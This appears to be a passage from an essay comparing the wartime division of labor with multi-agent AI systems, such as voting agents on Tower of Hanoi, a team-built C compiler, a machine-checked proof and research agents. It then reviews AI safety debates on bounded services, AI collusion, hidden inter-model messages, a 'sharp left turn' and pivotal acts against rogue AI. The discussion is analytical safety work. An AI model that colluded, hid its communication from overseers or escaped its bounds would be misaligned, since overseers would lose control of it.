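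Kittur objected to the usual practice of having a supervisor choose an outline before anyone knew much about the subject. In his system, the division of labor could change as results came in, unlike in Hora's watchmaking or the Los Alamos calculation. But the reviewers judged how useful an article seemed without testing whether its advice cleared the drain. Readers can also tolerate a weak paragraph, whereas 41 programmers had failed because of one wrong line. The researchers did not regard the system as a replacement for expert writers.

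### A million moves without an error

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, as in a computer program, a single error can ruin the result. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks in order of size. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves.

When researchers asked AI models to write out whole solutions to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the models did well up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves) and then failed. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a ten-disk version and found that an accumulation of small random errors explained the failures better than a breakdown in reasoning did. This is encouraging for splitting a task into short steps, because repeating a step can correct a random error.

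*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER gave each move to a fresh copy of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each copy received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It answered with one move and the new position, which MAKER passed to the next copy.

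Each agent therefore passed only one move and three short lists of numbers to the next. The position of the disks contained everything that mattered about the earlier moves, so no agent had to read a history. By contrast, a relay player's notes might run to ten pages and still lack a fact the next person needed.

### How the voting works

MAKER collected several answers at each step and accepted the first to lead every other by three votes. To see why this helps, suppose an answer needs a lead of *k* votes to win, each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same answer, which is the worst case.

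Take any order of votes in which the right answer wins after *n* wrong votes. It must have *n* + *k* right votes, so this order has probability *p*ⁿ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now reverse every vote. The wrong answer wins, and the probability is *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵏ. The first probability is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times the second, whatever *n* is. The right answer's total chance of winning is therefore larger than the wrong answer's by the same factor. One of them eventually wins, so the two chances add up to 1, and the chance that the step comes out right is

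1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

Every step must be right, so the chance of a perfect run is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of 1,048,575. The table assumes that a single vote is right 99.9 percent of the time.

| Lead needed to win (*k*) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Wrong steps expected in the whole run | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | 1,049 | practically zero |
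| 2 | about 1 in a million | 1.05 | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a failure about a thousand times rarer, so a task a thousand times as long needs a lead of only four for the same reliability. Even if each vote were right only 90 percent of the time, a required lead of eight would give a perfect run about 98 percent of the time.

The method works best with very small steps. If each agent made many moves before a vote, two correct answers would have to match on every move, and long correct answers would be rare. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per agent. At 99.9 percent accuracy per move, giving each agent 10,000 moves would multiply the cost of the run by more than 10,000. Tempus had the same problem because he had to assemble 1,000 parts in a row without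 an interruption.

### When the votes go wrong together

The formula assumes that every vote at every step has the same chance of being right, independently of the others. Votes from copies of one model may not be independent, because the copies share the same weaknesses. The researchers tested for this by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and found no step that it got wrong both times.

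The full run showed that errors were not always independent. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong much more often when the researchers kept long or badly formatted answers. Answers of more than about 700 tokens, or chunks of text, were wrong about a tenth of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. MAKER therefore discarded any answer that was too long or badly formatted and asked the model again, which removed some of the shared errors.

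Step 10,241 still took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the third peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. In the wrong answers the researchers printed, the model had mistaken disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg, where it would have landed on disk 2. One answer wrote the moved disk at the start of the list and another wrote it at the end. MAKER counted these as different answers, which split the wrong votes. The right answer won, and extra votes taken afterwards widened its lead.

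A few lines of code could have rejected that move as illegal. The researchers gave the models no such tools because they wanted to measure how reliable the models were by themselves. They acknowledged that a program could also solve the whole puzzle.

### What the researchers supplied

Before the run, Meyerson and colleagues decided what counted as a step, what information each agent would get and how many votes an answer needed. They also put the full strategy in every prompt, so an agent that followed it never had to plan. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone.

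Meyerson and colleagues distinguish "insight", which produces a plan, from "execution", which carries it out, and say they studied only execution. Their laboratory's announcement, Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes MAKER as flawless execution of a known plan and planning as the next step. Ord similarly divided the bomb project into insight and grind, and MAKER is very strong evidence that AI agents can do the grind.

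Every prompt also told the agent that the goal was to move the stack to the third peg, so the experiment is not evidence about secrecy. The agents could probably have followed the two rules without knowing the goal, but the researchers did not compare agents that were told it with agents that were not.

Meyerson and colleagues also suggest that agents with such narrow jobs would be easier to audit and less able to collude. This is plausible for an agent that sees only three lists of numbers, but the run could not test it because moving disks gives agents nothing to collude about.

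In a smaller experiment, the models did some of the work of breaking up the task. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and a rule for combining the answers, and others voted on the proposals. The agents then did the same for each simpler problem. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit by five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95 percent of the six-digit by six-digit ones. This goes further than the Hanoi run, because the agents chose how to split the problem. But people have known how to break up a multiplication for centuries, while the Manhattan Project had no established method for building a plutonium bomb in 1943.

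### A puzzle with hard steps

A slightly different puzzle showed the weakness of voting. In Checkers Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers stand in a row on either side of an empty square, and the player must swap the two groups by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave AI models the solution strategy, assigned each move to a separate call and used MAKER's voting rule with a required lead of three votes.

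OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76 percent of runs with 11 checkers on each side, 16 percent with 12 and none with 13, even though the puzzle with 13 takes only 195 moves. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, always succeeded with 14 checkers on each side and always failed with 15. The number of moves cannot explain those failures, because the model succeeded in 96 percent of runs with 16, which takes more moves.

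Pushkin and Abbé found that errors were concentrated on a few "hard steps", where the model was wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on these steps more likely. If each vote has a 40 percent chance of being right, the formula gives the right answer a 23 percent chance of winning when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and less than 2 percent when it needs a lead of ten.

A more general result in *Odds Law* (2026) explains why a bigger crowd may not help. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that something they all share has left each of them more likely to be wrong than right. Even when shared errors are milder, they limit how much extra voters add. If *γ* is the correlation between voters, *n* of them are worth only about

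*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. Using different models might help more than adding copies of the same one, since Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard steps differed greatly between models.

In most of the Checkers Jumping errors, the model chose a legal move but dropped or added a checker in a long row of the same color when it wrote out the new position. MAKER's format check required all 20 disks to appear exactly once, and a similar count of the checkers would probably have caught many of these mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé copied MAKER's voting but not its checks, so their results are stronger evidence against voting alone than against MAKER as a whole.

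Checks have limits too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyze a system that retries each step until an answer passes a check, then builds on it. They prove that allowing more retries makes the system less likely to run out of attempts but does not make the accepted answers any more accurate. To guarantee a 95 percent chance of getting *N* steps right, the share of accepted answers that are wrong must stay below

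1 − 0.95^(1/*N*)

For a million steps, that is about one in 20 million. A system that can repair earlier mistakes may work with a weaker check, but the guarantee assumes that an accepted error is never undone.

Pushkin and Abbé's own remedy was to have agents look further ahead when their votes on a move disagreed. Their system asked for predictions of the next eight moves, some starting from the previous position, and took a vote on what these implied for the current move. A model that got a step wrong when it started there sometimes got it right when it started from an earlier position. With 13 checkers on each side, this method raised o4-mini's success rate from zero to 76 percent but used nearly five times as many tokens as voting alone. The soldiers at Los Alamos had also needed to know how neighboring cards were connected before they could repair an error without rerunning the deck.

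## Teams of AI agents on large projects

The agents that each moved one disk followed a procedure that researchers had already divided into steps. On several larger projects in 2026, researchers gave AI agents a goal and let them divide up much of the work themselves. Automatic tests and proof checkers then did a good part of the integration. This worked well when a program could recognize a correct result but badly when only an expert could.

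### Sixteen agents and one compiler

A compiler translates code from a programming language into instructions a processor can carry out. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the language C from scratch. He gave them no internet access and asked for one that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

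The agents wrote a compiler in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions. It cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The final program had 100,000 lines of code, and the agents generated about 1,400 tokens for each line. The compiler built a working kernel for three processor families and passed 99 percent of the tests in most of the standard suites.

No agent managed the others, so each claimed a job, such as handling "if" statements, by writing a small text file named after it in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same job, the version-control software made the second pick another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its own copy of the code, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. A new session then started with no memory of the last, so the agents kept notes on their progress and failed approaches. The programmers in Ought's relay had also left notes,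 but the website they used could confirm only a final answer, while Carlini's tests showed each new session which parts of the program already worked.

Each job an agent claimed was a bounded task, but Claude's overall instruction was to keep going until the compiler was perfect. Yudkowsky's definition of limited scope rules out this kind of open-ended instruction. A loop restarted each agent indefinitely, though one agent accidentally typed a command that killed its own loop.

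Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because the agents would solve whatever problem the tests defined, even if it was the wrong one. He gathered test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known programs with the new compiler, and added tests whenever he noticed a new kind of mistake. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he introduced stricter checks on every change. The agents also tended to spend hours on tests without making progress, so he included a quick option that ran only 1 or 10 percent of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something, but different agents got different samples, so together they covered the full set.

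### A job that would not divide

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. But because the Linux kernel was a single enormous job, all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes, so the team did no better than one agent would have.

Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to keep the agents from all hitting the same bug. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve the remainder, and the agent could narrow it down by recompiling some of those files with GCC. If 100 files in the kernel trigger bugs, an agent that tries a random 1 percent of the files will hit one of those bugs on average, and probably not the same one as another agent.

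Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together. If it compiles a random fraction *f* of the files, the sample includes a given bad file with probability *f*, but a given bad pair with probability of only about *f*². At 10 percent, those probabilities are about 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Finding these pairs required another search technique. The pairs resemble the boxes of uranium on both sides of the wall at Oak Ridge, except that a failed compiler test took only a few minutes of computing and hurt nobody.

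The method also required a finished compiler of the same kind as the one being built. The Manhattan Project had no working bomb in which Los Alamos could replace one part at a time.

Some processors start Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage must fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents never met this limit. Claude's compiler produced correct code that took up more than 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC for this stage instead. The rest of its output ran more slowly than code GCC compiled with all optimizations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such limitations, but new features and fixes frequently broke what already worked.

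He had chosen parts of the design himself and given some agents wider roles. One merged duplicate code, and another criticized the structure of the whole program. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the result. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was generally impressed and saw AI coding as automating implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

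### A proof that a computer could check

Mathematicians can use a stricter test than Carlini's. On December 2 and 3, 2026, Google DeepMind posted two papers, 261 pages in all, in which AI agents proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but some larger number systems lack this property. If √−5 is allowed as a number, then 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. A structure called the class group measures how badly unique factorization fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average across number systems like the one with √−5, which are called imaginary quadratic fields.

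The agents proved the prediction for the prime number 5. In this case, the prediction concerns the elements of the class group whose fifth power is the identity, the group's equivalent of 1. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the average number of these elements per field is exactly 2. The number is always 1, 5, 25 or a higher power of 5, so an average of 2 means that at most a quarter of the fields have any besides the identity.

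Mathematicians had settled the same question for 3 in 1971, but for 5 they could not even show that the average had an upper limit, according to *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The best earlier result, from 2000, bounded the total over all fields up to size *X* by roughly *X* to the power 5/4, but the conjecture required a multiple of *X*. For fields up to a trillion, the earlier bound is about a thousand times too large.

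The agents ran on an unreleased version of Gemini 4, in two multi-agent systems called Cogentic and Aletheia2. Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and a visiting researcher at DeepMind, guided them and was the only human collaborator. Cogentic also translated the main theorems of both papers into Lean, a program that checks every inference in a proof. Lean verified them without any added axioms, which an agent could have used to assume the hard part instead of proving it.

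A long proof suits a team because its parts connect through exact statements. An agent that needs an intermediate result, or lemma, can rely on its statement without reading its proof. If the lemma differs slightly from what a later step requires, Lean rejects that step. A proved lemma stays true whatever it is combined with, so the proof can't fail the way the Apollo 1 cabin did, where separately approved features were deadly together. An expert must still confirm that the formal theorem matches what Cohen and Lenstra meant, but this takes far less work than checking 261 pages.

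Two mathematicians had also stated the goal 42 years earlier, so the agents didn't have to decide which result was worth having. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a similar division of labor in AI mathematics that November. People still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to make sense of the results.

### When a team does better than one agent

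Carlini does not report giving a single agent the same budget, so we cannot tell from his project how much the team helped. Kim, Gu and colleagues made that comparison on smaller tasks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and matched computing budgets. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change for two kinds of team, one in which the agents worked separately and one in which a coordinating agent handed out the work and combined the results.

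| Task | One agent's success rate | Change with separate agents | Change with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Routine office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Financial analysis was easy to divide among agents. One could read company filings while another read regulatory news and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting. In a coordinated team, one agent handled the recipe, another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third did necessary work. Since the team had no more computing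 than the single agent, every message left less of it for reasoning.

Kim and colleagues say dividing the Minecraft tasks did harm because the tasks were sequential. MAKER's moves were just as sequential, but dividing them worked because each agent received everything it needed. Sequential work seems hard to divide mainly when the next worker needs more of the history than the last one passes on.

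The researchers also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time on its own. The strongest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Newer models exceed 45 percent on many more tasks, so a developer today might have less reason to use a team for jobs of this size. Their formula correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 percent of the cases held back to test it, but it explained only about 37 percent of the variation in performance. A simpler version using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36 percent, so detailed measurements of coordination added very little.

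The study estimated that separate agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centrally coordinated agents by a factor of 4.4. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, as estimated from the agents' logs. The number of failed tasks rose much less, with separate agents failing on 63 percent of tasks and single agents on about 53 percent, or 1.2 times as often. A program joined the separate agents' answers together without a vote like MAKER's, so the comparison probably understates what agents can do without a coordinator.

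A coordinator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, as Apollo's integration offices were supposed to, but only if it has enough information to recognize it. Kim and colleagues point out that a single agent keeps everything it has learned in one memory, while members of a team must compress what they have learned into messages. They did not test this by giving each agent a fact the others had no way to find. All the teams had the same tools, so an agent could often look up what another had missed. Their results are therefore of little use for understanding a case like Abelson's, in which neither the Navy nor the Army could look up what the other knew.

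Larger teams also have drawbacks. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications, and each agent used the fewest tokens when the team had about eight. Beyond that, each added agent increased the number of tokens the others used. This is unsurprising if many pairs have to communicate, since eight agents form 28 pairs and 16 form 120. Carlini's 16 agents hardly communicated directly and coordinated through the code, the notes and the tests.

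### Good engineering and a rejected paper

Scientific research has no equivalent of GCC or Lean for checking whether an agent has found something worth knowing. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, assigned six agents to successive stages of research and tried four times to produce a machine-learning paper. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth led to a paper at an experimental venue that required AI systems as first authors.

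By that summer, engineering was no longer the obstacle. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to a Claude Opus 4.8 agent that could delegate work to subagents. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a tabular model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and GPUs for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results.

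The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The researchers nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

Both authors found the agents' first ideas similar to their own early approaches, but the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent spent half of its credit. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tables, objected that its agent had made "a huge leap" in concluding from a few unsuccessful signals that no useful signal existed. Los Alamos, by contrast, had spent three months confirming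 its measurements before it gave up the plutonium gun.

An AI reviewer had read each draft as a conference referee would and accepted none in fifteen rounds of revision. It made many of the same criticisms as the human experts, including that the personality traits in one study looked hand-picked. But it listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have designed a better experiment. It is unclear how well the reviewer could judge papers, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

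Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures. They also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents had started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them.

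The team's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to explain why this weakness could matter a great deal. If agents do a share *s* of a project a hundred times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/100)

If agents do half the work, the project goes about twice as fast. If they do 90 percent, it goes about nine times as fast, and the other tenth takes up most of the remaining time. Agents already do well at tasks with a clear measure of success, such as making a model run faster, but the essay leaves open how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research.

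### Choosing between proposals

A person who manages many agents must decide which projects to start. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could help with this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for research on AI safety, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussing the scores and dropping judgments that the researchers were not strongly confident in raised agreement between them from 53 to 68 percent. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time.

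The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. With 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40 and 60 percent 95 percent of the time, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different research questions. If those were among the 92, it chose correctly on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence of a reason, which is that models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered the question when both addressed the same one.

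Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues caution that 92 pairs are too few to say much about which models judge better. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger study, compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents in four areas of computer science with what human researchers in each area had gone on to study. The agents were better at finding the directions people pursued than at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. Proposals with ideas that appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests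 that people had mostly passed over those ideas for good reason rather than overlooked them.

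## How far the precedents apply to sequences of AI tasks

The five questions about how the pieces came to fit together have different answers in each of the historical and AI cases.

| Case | Who defined the tasks | What the workers knew | Where the pieces came together | Test of the whole | Who could stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calutron operators | Physicists and engineers | How to keep a needle in range | In the later calutrons, then at Los Alamos | None before Hiroshima | Operators could stop one calutron but not the magnet |
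| Punch-card group | Two physicists and a mathematician | At first only the steps, later their meaning and purpose | In the deck of cards | A rehearsal by hand, then the July 1945 bomb test | Their supervisor |
| Manhattan Project | Groves, Oppenheimer and the heads of the sites | Perhaps 1 percent knew the goal | At Los Alamos and in Groves's office | One test of the plutonium bomb, none of the uranium bomb | The President and the Secretary of War |
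| Apollo | NASA and its contractors | The goal, their own part and its boundaries | On panels of engineers and at the launch site | Ground tests, then complete flights | Review boards before launch, mainly crew and controllers afterwards |
| Ought's relay | The players | The puzzle and earlier players' notes | In a shared program | A website that confirmed correct answers | The organizers |
| MAKER | Researchers | The goal, the strategy and the current position | In a program that counted votes | Whether the disks reached the third peg | The researchers |
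| C compiler | The agents, guided by Carlini's tests | The goal, the code and the notes | In the shared code | Test suites and the Linux kernel | Carlini |
| Number theory proof | Pagano and the agents | The exact statement to prove | In a formal proof | The proof checker Lean | Pagano and Google DeepMind |
| Research papers | The agents, from a question they received | The question and their own results | In one agent that could delegate | Human experts' reviews | The researchers |

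The cases that worked had tasks chosen by someone who understood the whole job, a test that could show the result was wrong in time to fix it, or, most often, both. By contrast, Ought's players had a website that checked only finished answers, and the research agents' papers still failed after an AI reviewer criticized them.

Most of the narrow jobs in the Manhattan Project were physical, such as building plants and running machines, whereas the AI agents produced moves, code, proofs and papers. The agents' nearest historical match is the punch-card group, which had about twenty operators, rather than the workforce of half a million that makes the precedent impressive. None of the AI experiments compared agents that knew the purpose of their work with agents that did not, so all the evidence about secrecy comes from people.

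### Capable models in narrow roles

The argument for dividing up AI work does not have to assume secrecy or weak workers. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform some task, including developing new services. His later "open agency" adds a structure of roles, in which some models propose a variety of plans, most of which are discarded. Other models criticize the plans and help people choose, and others carry out the chosen plan as bounded tasks with budgets and schedules.

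Drexler had in mind jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, which need many skills over a long period and that organizations already divide roughly this way. He thought a single system was fine for driving a car, where decisions have to be quick.

He also stressed that dividing the labor does not require models with narrow abilities. A very capable model could fill any or all of the roles. A model given a bounded task can also have broad knowledge of the world, which, as Drexler points out, can make a system better even at a task as limited as translation.

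This makes the calutron operators a poor precedent for his proposal. A very capable model with a narrow job is more like one of Lawrence's physicists at the control panel, and by Nichols's account the physicists lost to the operators because they could not stop adjusting the knobs. Apollo is a better match because the engineers on its change boards were experts, and NASA relied on the boards' authority over changes and did not need to keep anyone ignorant.

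An open agency depends heavily on the critics that evaluate its plans. Choosing one plan out of *N* conveys at most log₂ *N* bits of information about what the chooser wants. Someone who picks the best of 1,024 plans supplies only ten bits, while a detailed plan may contain many thousands of bits. One critic of the proposal suggested having people compare plans two at a time, with the model revising after each comparison. The same 1,024 plans would then yield up to 512 bits, one per pair.

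More feedback helps only if the feedback is good. Since even the best model in *TASTE* was barely distinguishable from guessing, people would still have to do much of the criticism, at least for research.

Drexler would let the models that develop a plan exchange messages that people can't read, as long as the plan consists of concrete actions and its explanation stands up to scrutiny. Apollo's reviewers also judged designs without following all the thinking behind them. This usually worked, but the Apollo 13 oxygen tank passed seven checks that might have caught its fault.

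### The whole problem in one silo

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in 2022 that if AI is divided into separate services, either the services "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and do not matter, or one of them is intelligent enough to pose the whole problem of making advanced AI safe. He addressed this to an imaginary Drexler and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the proposals he was criticizing.

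Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while its good behavior does not. If that happened inside one service, confining it would not improve its aims. He thought Drexler was trying to avoid this problem rather than solve it.

The Manhattan Project fits the dilemma well. The calutron operators could not have designed a bomb. Most of the knowledge needed to do so was at Los Alamos, where the most damaging spies also worked. Groves could make most of his workforce fairly harmless by telling them little, but doing the same at Los Alamos would have made the laboratory useless. Compartmentalization let him concentrate security on a much smaller group, but his investigators still missed Fuchs.

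Drexler answered that his argument never assumed limited intelligence. He thinks even superintelligent systems would find it hard to collude under conditions that developers could easily create. This resolves the first half of the dilemma, since his services need not be weak. The second half remains, because a single very capable system could do harm without colluding. Drexler's remaining protection is to give such a system a bounded task and limited resources, and to have other systems check its proposals.

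In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes a critic who treats the dilemma as a matter of degree. More powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. On this view, services of intermediate power might be both safe enough and useful, but nobody has shown whether such a range exists or how wide it is.

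Competition could push developers out of that range. Soares expected undivided systems to become dangerous before people working with divided ones could do anything about it. Peter McCluskey, another critic in Hanson's essay, considered an AI project to cure cancer in which people would check each subtask. He guessed that the checks might delay a cure by hours or by months, and found the example unsettling because a long delay would tempt people to use a single agent instead. The Manhattan Project had more time than its leaders believed, because Germany was far from having a bomb.

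Hanson thinks the critics underestimate how much structure large systems need. Economists have long studied when a firm should make something itself and when it should buy it. Firms tend to keep work in-house if it needs close coordination with their main decisions or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms are usually more efficient. Hanson suspects AI researchers of a mistake similar to that of Marx and Engels, who expected one main monopolist to dominate each industry and these monopolists to merge into a few giant firms.

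In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler observes that systems with many components have since become dominant and that coordinating them has become central. This gives his view some support, but Kim and colleagues found that using a team of agents helps less as the single agent gets better. Safety may therefore increasingly have to be a developer's reason for dividing up a moderately sized job, and the developer may have to accept worse performance.

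### Problems that resist division

John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, doubts that people can divide most intellectual problems well. He was criticizing proposals in which many copies of a human-like model each answer a small part of a question and pass their answers up a hierarchy. He drew his evidence from ordinary work. A business owner knows what a contract has to achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth argued that an owner who also knew the law would usually write a better contract than the two together. People have had good reason for centuries to learn how to divide such work well, and he thinks they have not.

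He saw Ought's relay as confirmation. A participant told him that progress mostly did not accumulate, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. If the participant is right, even the relay's few successes are poor evidence that dividing up the work helps.

An engineer who shared his doubts described how teams of ten had designed better devices than any one member could have. The members constantly explained their parts to one another, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be to change the software. He expected the project to collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time on it. Apollo's managers also seem to have thought that people needed to explain their parts to one another, since they held many meetings.

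Wentworth's opponents replied that organizations divide problems all the time, and that nearly every start-up that sells for more than $100 million has over 100 employees. Wentworth answered that hiring is more a result of success than a cause of it, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. A hundred people can do more in a month than one person, but he doubts that they can if none of them takes on a large part of the problem.

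He does accept that production lines and competitive markets with many interchangeable products divide work well. He was more hopeful about mathematics than about anything involving the real world. The later evidence fits this fairly closely, since agents succeeded with a computer-checkable proof but failed with research papers, which a computer could not check.

Wentworth sets a high standard because he is considering factorization as the main way to make AI safe. That would require dividing every subproblem, then every part of each subproblem, and a single failure could be fatal. If 500 subproblems each had an independent 99 percent chance of dividing cleanly, the chance of all 500 doing so would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent.

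A decisive project needs less than this. Groves had to find only one route to a bomb, and he could leave some problems undivided. When the plutonium gun failed, Oppenheimer put the people who understood implosion in one laboratory and let them talk to each other. A developer could similarly give a hard part of a project to people or to one AI agent and divide the rest, but giving it to an agent would bring back the problem of Soares's silo.

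### Pivotal acts and distributed processes

Yudkowsky doubts that AI systems weak enough to be safe could ever achieve enough. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) quotes his conclusion that "there are no pivotal weak acts." He argues that preventing everyone else from building a dangerous AGI takes a great deal of power, so a system that could do it would not be weak enough to be safe for that reason. He also asks why people would need to wait for AI at all if a weak system were enough. His example of the power required is burning all the world's GPUs, the processors that run most AI, though he does not recommend it.

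The argument applies just as well to the combined work as to each task, so the Manhattan Project is not a counterexample, even though many of its workers had little power. Most of the jobs that went into the bomb were harmless, but that made the bomb no less dangerous. A developer who checked every AI task separately could likewise miss the danger of the finished product.

A better answer to Yudkowsky's question about waiting is that a project may lack labor rather than ideas. By 1942 physicists had a reasonable idea of how to enrich uranium, but the United States had no plants for it. Some defensive projects may also be out of reach today because they would take too many hours of engineering, and bounded agents could supply those hours.

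Drexler suggests a project of this kind, which would use AI for engineering design, strategic planning and exercises in which one team attacks and another defends. It would aim to build the physical basis for a "defensively stable world" before a hostile AI became strong enough to interfere. The defenders could then gather enormous resources and limit what a future attacker could get. Drexler compares this to bolting a table to the floor so that nobody can flip it. The plan depends on the defenders moving first, and on people agreeing which defenses to build and who should control them.

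Andrew Critch accepts that no single safe system could perform a pivotal act, but concludes that nobody should attempt one alone. He prefers a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each make part of the change. His example is an "immune system" against AI, with a more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed different parts.

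Critch prefers the process because changes that come in pieces do not transform the whole world at once and are less likely to frighten other laboratories into racing for a pivotal act of their own. He also argues that a laboratory planning to destroy other people's property would need employees willing to do it, and that its managers might reasonably worry about what else those employees would do.

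The first commenter on the essay, who is Yudkowsky according to another commenter, says that the process sounds less frightening only because Critch leaves it vague. The commenter asks who would control the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to a country that refused to take part. These are fair questions. In the essay, Critch sets aside whether his example would work and admits that the coordination would be very difficult.

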